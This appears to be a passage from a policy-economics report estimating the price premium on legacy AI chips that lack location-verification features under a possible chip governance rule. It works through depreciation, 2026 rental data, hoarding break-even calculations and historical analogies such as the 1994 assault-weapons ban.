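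Most of these chips belong to companies that have no plans to sell them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips for sale at any time will be far smaller than the total stock, as it was with the assault weapons in people's homes in 1994.

### How long a chip stays useful

Some chip owners write off accelerators over about three years and others over up to six. For an H100 that cost $25,000, the average price Epoch AI assumes, the annual expense is $8,333 over three years or $4,167 over six. Cloud companies have an interest in the longer period because it raises their reported profits.

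*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says that better chips keep arriving and that heat may make heavily used ones fail sooner. But it also says that owners can move old chips to easier work, and that a new data centre's revenue typically exceeds its initial cost after "only a few quarters". That last claim looks optimistic for an H100. At $2.35 an hour, even a chip rented out around the clock would take nearly 15 months to earn back its price, not counting the cost of the server, the building or the electricity.

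Chips can keep working long after operators stop using them for the most demanding jobs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use chips intensively for five to six years and then for lighter work for several more.

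Reliable failure rates are scarce, but Jean Zay's plan to reuse its chips after six years allows a rough inference. If 10% of chips failed each year, only 53% would be left after six years, compared with 74% at 5% a year. Jean Zay's failure rate is probably nearer 5%, unless it replaces many chips along the way.

### Whether the 2026 shortage helped older chips

In 2026, rents rose for older chips that can still do much of the work of new ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rents were up 40%. Parameter gives the prices behind that increase as $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and about $2.35 afterwards. Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) show a further rise by August.

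The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a comparison of GPU rents in October, using prices from Ornn Data, but two reports of it disagree about how much rents had risen. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says H200 rents had risen 160% since January and H100 rents 35%. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% for the H200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. Asianet Newsable says rents exceeded a six-year depreciation schedule by 9% to 143%, so the Russian article may have confused the two measures.

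The posted prices in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* go back further and show less benefit for old chips. The last three rows of the table are his medians for chips grouped by release date.

| Chip | Period | Rent per chip-hour, or change |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2025 to spring 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 |
| H100 | January to August 2026 | Just under $2 to nearly $3 |
| B200 | January to August 2026 | Just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
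| H200 | January to October 2026 | Up 143% or 160% |
| H100 | January to October 2026 | Up 35% or 54% |
| A100 | January to October 2026 | Up, perhaps by 9% |
| Released 2024 or later | October 2024 to November 2026 | $2.12 to $5.45 |
| Released 2020–2023 | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.35 to $1.60 |
| Older | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.77 to $1.06 |

Rents for the newest group rose steeply partly because the mix of chips on offer changed. Nvidia shipped its first B200s in late 2024, so the October 2024 median is very unlikely to include them. The other two groups are more informative. Rents for 2020–2023 chips rose 19% in two years, while rents for older chips fell 40%.

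The shortage didn't build steadily either. In Ornn's data, H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter of 2026 to about 23% below their January level, then recovered from April. SemiAnalysis found that H100 rents rose over the winter, but it tracks one-year contracts, which may move differently from short rentals.

Resale prices outside China are harder to find. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected second-hand prices up to March 2026, before most of the rise in rents. A 40-gigabyte A100 sold for $1,900, down 84% from its launch price, and a 16-gigabyte V100, an older model, sold for $60, down 99%. The shortage may have raised these prices since then. By October, 32-gigabyte V100s were selling at a markup of about $200.

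In China, rents for some old chips fell despite the shortage. *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*, from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market, reports that H100 rents were rising in September 2026 while H800 rents were falling. An H800 server cost 69,000 yuan a month on an annual contract, down 9% from August, because customers wanted faster models. Owners of legacy accelerators can't count on a shortage to keep rents up once buyers consider their chips second best.

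### What a hoarder needs to break even

Consider a dealer who buys new accelerators just before a requirement starts and stores them. He forgoes interest on his money at a rate r, and pays for storage, insurance and failures at a rate s. Meanwhile the market price of a governed chip (one with the required feature) of equal performance falls at a rate d. To break even after t years, he must sell at a premium over the governed chip of

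e^((r + s + d)t) − 1.

Suppose interest (r) is 10% a year, storage (s) is 5% and depreciation (d) is 30%. A dealer who buys an H100 for $25,000 has to sell it for $33,700 after two years to cover the purchase price, interest and storage. An equivalent governed chip would then sell for $13,700, so the dealer needs a premium of $20,000, or 146%. After one year, the required premium is 57%. If chips didn't lose value, it would be 16% after one year and 35% after two.

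Current data can replace the assumed 30%. Epoch AI estimates that new chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a given amount of computing power gets about 23% cheaper each year, a continuous rate of 26%. After launch, the A100's resale price fell at an average continuous rate of 32% a year, and the V100's fell at 65%. The accounting schedules give two more estimates. The table keeps r at 10% and s at 5%.

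| How fast chips lose value | Premium needed after one year | Premium needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 16% | 35% |
| Six-year write-off | 39% | 102% |
| As fast as new chips improve | 51% | 128% |
| 30% a year | 57% | 146% |
| A100's average | 59% | 154% |
| Three-year write-off | 74% | 305% |
| V100's average | 123% | 398% |

The V100 row overstates how much value a new chip would lose in its first two years, because it averages over nearly eight years and *DumpsterCluster* finds that chips lose value faster as they age. The A100's average may overstate this loss too.

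Even so, few of the goods in the earlier cases rose enough in price to cover a cost like this. Handgun magazine prices rose 127% in the two years to 1995, which would not have repaid a dealer whose stock lost value as A100s did. Assault rifle prices rose 31% over the same two years, which would not have repaid the dealer even if the stock had lost no value.

If H100 resale prices rose by 35% in a year like 2026, however, matching the lower estimate for rents, a dealer could sell his stored chips for 14% less than equal governed chips and still break even. He would therefore profit without any premium. But he would be betting on a shortage of computing power, and he could make the same bet with governed chips.

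### Why using a chip pays better than storing it

A chip keeps its exemption while in use, so its owner can collect both its earnings and any later premium. An H100 rented out for 70% of the year at $2.35 an hour brings in about $14,400. If half of that goes on electricity, staff, the building and the rest of the server, the owner keeps $7,200, or 29% of the purchase price.

The dealer who stored the chip has to make up that income when he sells it. After one year, an equal governed chip is worth $18,500 at a 30% rate of decline, and the price gap between an unused legacy accelerator and a used one would have to be 39% of that amount. A buyer who wants the chip for computing has no reason to pay that much more for an unused one. Heavy use does wear a chip out, but Jean Zay's experience suggests that a year of it reduces the chip's value by much less than 39%.

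Prices in China give a similar figure. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026, when the highest rent was 85,000 yuan a month. An owner who stored the server for a year would lose up to 1.02 million yuan in rent, or 30% of its price, before deducting running costs. SMM cautions that the server price is a single quote.

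Firms expecting a governance requirement are therefore likely to buy early for their own use, as haulage firms did before the 2007 engine standard. Storage makes sense mainly for owners who can't use their chips yet. They may be waiting for electricity or data centre space, so chips can sit idle even in a shortage. These chips return to the market when buyers appear. In September 2026, about 100 H100 servers from an order of about 300 left a bonded warehouse in Hong Kong, and buyers had to pay in full before moving them.

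### How quickly the legacy share shrinks

On the day a requirement starts, every existing accelerator is a legacy accelerator. The legacy share of computing power then falls as governed chips arrive. If installed capacity doubles every ten months and nobody retires any chips, the legacy share is 19% after two years and 8% after three. That doubling rate matches the 2.3-fold annual growth Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips since 2019, though more recent growth has been faster.

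| Growth of total capacity | Legacy share after two years | Legacy share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stop growing on the start date | 35% | 27% |
| 2.3-fold a year | 19% | 8% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 16% | 6% |
| Threefold a year, as in 2025 | 11% | 4% |
| 4.6-fold a year (agentic inference) | 5% | 1% |

The first row assumes that chip sales, after growing 2.5-fold a year, stay at the rate they had reached by the start date. The last row measures capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agentic measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, where newer hardware has improved most. Legacy accelerators would become unimportant sooner for this kind of work.

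Retirements would lower the legacy share further. If each year owners scrapped or lost 10% of their legacy accelerators and total capacity still grew 2.5-fold, the legacy share after two years would be 13%.

Even when legacy accelerators make up a small share of the world's computing power, they won't sell at a premium unless enough buyers want them. Suppose buyers who account for 5% of computing power will pay extra to avoid location checks, and everyone else is willing to sell to them. Legacy accelerators then stay plentiful until their share falls to 5%, which takes 3.3 years if total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Scarcity begins after 1.8 years if those buyers account for 20%, and after five years if they account for 1%.

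In practice, the premium could begin earlier, since the largest owners may not sell. If the five companies that own 71% of capacity keep their chips, the remaining legacy accelerators fall to 5% of the total in 1.9 years. Traders might also pay a little extra from the start, because a 30% premium expected in 3.3 years would be worth about 7% of the chip's price today, assuming the same interest, storage and loss of value as before.

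Unlike most premiums in the earlier cases, a chip premium would start small and could grow only slowly while the chips became obsolete.

### Ordinary firms

A firm that may lawfully buy new chips and doesn't mind a location check should pay almost nothing extra for a legacy accelerator, and at most what the check would cost it. Assuming that installing the software and dealing with false alarms cost $250 a year, the total over four years would be $1,000, or 4% of a $25,000 H100. The premium would fall as the chip aged, because fewer years of savings would remain.

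The assault rifle case supports this prediction best, because near-copies of the banned rifles were legal. The truck case also supports it, but suggests that it could fail if buyers expect the new products to be unreliable. Haulage firms rushed to buy trucks before 2007 partly because they feared that the newer ones would break down. Operators might likewise rush to buy accelerators without governance features if they thought that a faulty check could interrupt a customer's work.

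A rush to buy before a ban would add few chips. Nearly all leading accelerators depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and memory supply was already limiting production in late 2025. Firms could compete for places in the queue, as truck buyers did in 2026, but factories could not double their output the way American gun makers did in 1994.

### Privacy-minded firms

Some lawful buyers will dislike the check itself, for instance because their customers insist on secrecy. Like pistol owners who wanted a 15-round magazine after 1994, they can't get what they want from any new product. From this comparison, one might expect a large premium on chips without the check.

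The premium should be much smaller for chips than for magazines, because computing power is a far larger expense for its buyers. Epoch AI's analysis found that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at leading AI companies. Paying 20% more for all its computing power would raise such a firm's total costs by 11% to 12%, and few firms would pay that much only to keep a server from reporting which country it is in.

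Old chips also cost more to run. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so a buyer who uses A100s pays for about three times as much electricity for the same work. At some point the electricity alone makes the old chip too expensive, whatever its purchase price, and both the demand and the premium disappear. Some car owners similarly stopped buying R-12 and let the air conditioning in their old cars fail.

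A premium of 5% to 30% seems plausible for this group, and it would probably take two or three years to appear. This range is a judgement, since there are no matched sales to test it against. An owner could still lose money on a chip with such a premium. If a legacy accelerator carries a 20% premium after two years in which new chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, it sells for about 71% of its original price.

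### Buyers barred from lawful supply

A buyer who isn't allowed to buy new accelerators might pay several times the normal price for a legacy one, because he can't otherwise get the computing power. The B300's price in China supports this prediction, since it rose steeply once smuggling became harder.

A working location check would make legacy accelerators more attractive to smugglers. If a smuggler expects investigators to trace one in five governed servers before he gets paid, but only one in twenty legacy ones, he can pay up to 19% more for the legacy server and make the same profit. If the checks are easy to defeat, this advantage disappears and he will prefer newer chips.

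Owners in permitted countries might at first see little of the premium that Chinese buyers pay. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 0.5% of the 125 million that could exist worldwide at the end of 2027. With so many potential sellers, smugglers wouldn't need to offer much above the ordinary price, and most of the premium would go to the people taking the risk. Owners would get more of it in countries where few of them are willing to sell to smugglers.

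Barred buyers also want faster chips, and Chinese customers were already moving on from the H800 to get them in 2026. They would therefore pay a high premium for legacy accelerators only until newer chips were enough of an improvement to justify the risk of getting caught with them.

### How the terms of the rule change these predictions

The table covers the terms of the rule one at a time. The predictions are about lawful buyers, because barred buyers would be breaking the law under every version of the rule.

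| Term of the rule | Before the start date | After the start date | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Little time to buy early | Smaller exempt stock, earlier premium | A100 in China, 2022 |
| Long notice | Many orders, limited by factories | Larger exempt stock, later premium or none | R-22, trucks in 2026 |
| Free resale | Some dealers stock up | Open premium if enough buyers object to checks | Handgun magazines |
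| Exemption ends on sale | Firms buy for their own use | No resale premium, perhaps higher rents | Berkeley homes |
| Compulsory retrofit by a deadline | Little reason to buy early | Premium falls to zero by the deadline | Underground tanks |
| Retrofit impossible, no end date | Strongest reason to buy early | Premium lasts until the chips are obsolete | Machine guns, apart from ageing |

Advance notice matters more for accelerators than it did for guns. In 1994, a year of extra production added less than a tenth to the stock of assault weapons. If the stock of accelerators grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's notice adds 150% to it even if nobody buys early, while a month's notice adds 8%. On any later date, the legacy share would be 2.3 times as large with a year's notice as with a month's. Long notice would therefore reduce the premium on legacy accelerators and exempt far more computing power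 from the requirement.

The lawful premium would be highest if the ban came at short notice, owners could resell freely and the chips could not be retrofitted. Even then, it would be unlikely to follow machine gun prices, because an M16 from 1985 does the same job as a new one, while an accelerator falls further behind new chips every year. A compulsory retrofit would remove the lawful premium most reliably, provided that the chips could take the required feature. If the retrofit were optional, unaltered chips would still carry a premium, and they would grow scarcer as other owners installed the update.

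If the exemption ended on sale, as in the June version of the Chip Security Act, any premium would appear in rents. The same limits would apply to that premium, because customers could also rent governed chips.

### Whether a small stock is enough to do harm

One objection is that safety depends on the number of legacy chips rather than their share, since the chips would still exist even if their share were only 6%. If 125 million H100-equivalents were exempt from a requirement at the end of 2027, 0.1% of them would be 125,000. That is more than the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4.

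This objection is correct about capability. As the legacy share falls, these chips matter less to the AI industry as a whole, but a group that needs a fixed amount of computing power for something dangerous can still find it. The market price would give little warning, because a purchase of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 0.1% of the exempt stock, too little to move the price if owners were selling freely. Magazine prices were also a poor guide to criminal use after 1994.

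Buying that much computing power in the oldest chips would be harder. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 317,000 A100s, or $600 million at the March 2026 price. Epoch AI's shipment estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023. A buyer who wanted a third of that number would push up the second-hand price and attract attention. Someone who only wants to run an existing model needs far less computing power. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a model with 70 billion parameters on V100s that cost $60 each, and such cards would still be affordable at any plausible premium.

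### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let people do more with the chips they have, so legacy accelerators may stay useful longer than their age suggests. Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year. A stock of chips that could not run a dangerous model in 2028 might therefore be able to run an equivalent one in 2029.

The effect on the premium is less certain. An algorithm that halves the computing power a task needs helps owners of governed chips just as much, so it gives nobody a new reason to prefer a legacy accelerator. It can raise the price of both kinds of chip if cheaper AI makes people use much more of it. *Какая амортизация GPU?* offers this explanation for the higher rents of 2026. Owners of old chips would gain relative to owners of new ones only if the algorithms suited old hardware especially well, for example by needing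 less memory. The 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity suggests that the advantage has recently gone to new hardware.

Accelerators cost less to store if they stay useful for longer. If better algorithms cut an accelerator's yearly loss of value from 30% to 15%, the premium a hoarder needs after two years falls from 146% to 82%. That is probably still more than a privacy-minded firm would pay.

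### A worldwide shortage of chips

The governance premium can be measured only by comparing a legacy accelerator with an equal governed chip sold in the same place on the same day. Without that comparison, a shortage could be mistaken for a premium. H100 rents rose by at least 35% in the first ten months of 2026 with no location requirement in force. If one had started that January, many people would have attributed the increase to the exemption. A glut would hide a real premium. If all chip prices fell by 30% and legacy accelerators carried a 10% premium, they would sell for 23% less than before, and the exemption would look worthless.

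A shortage can also raise the premium if governed chips take months to arrive. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* puts delivery times for some Blackwell products at three to seven months in early 2026. If an H100 earns $7,200 a year after costs, getting one five months sooner is worth $3,000, or 12% of its price. A seller with legacy accelerators in stock could charge extra for faster delivery, but so could anyone with governed chips ready to ship. Price comparisons should therefore leave out chips that buyers have to wait for.

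Buyers who are short of computing power may also stop caring about a location check. In September 2026, one Chinese customer asked to rent 16 H100 servers for three months and was willing to take 10 H200 servers instead. Customers like this want a certain amount of computing power and would probably accept a governed chip if it were available sooner. A privacy premium may be easier to observe once supply has caught up with demand and buyers can be more selective.
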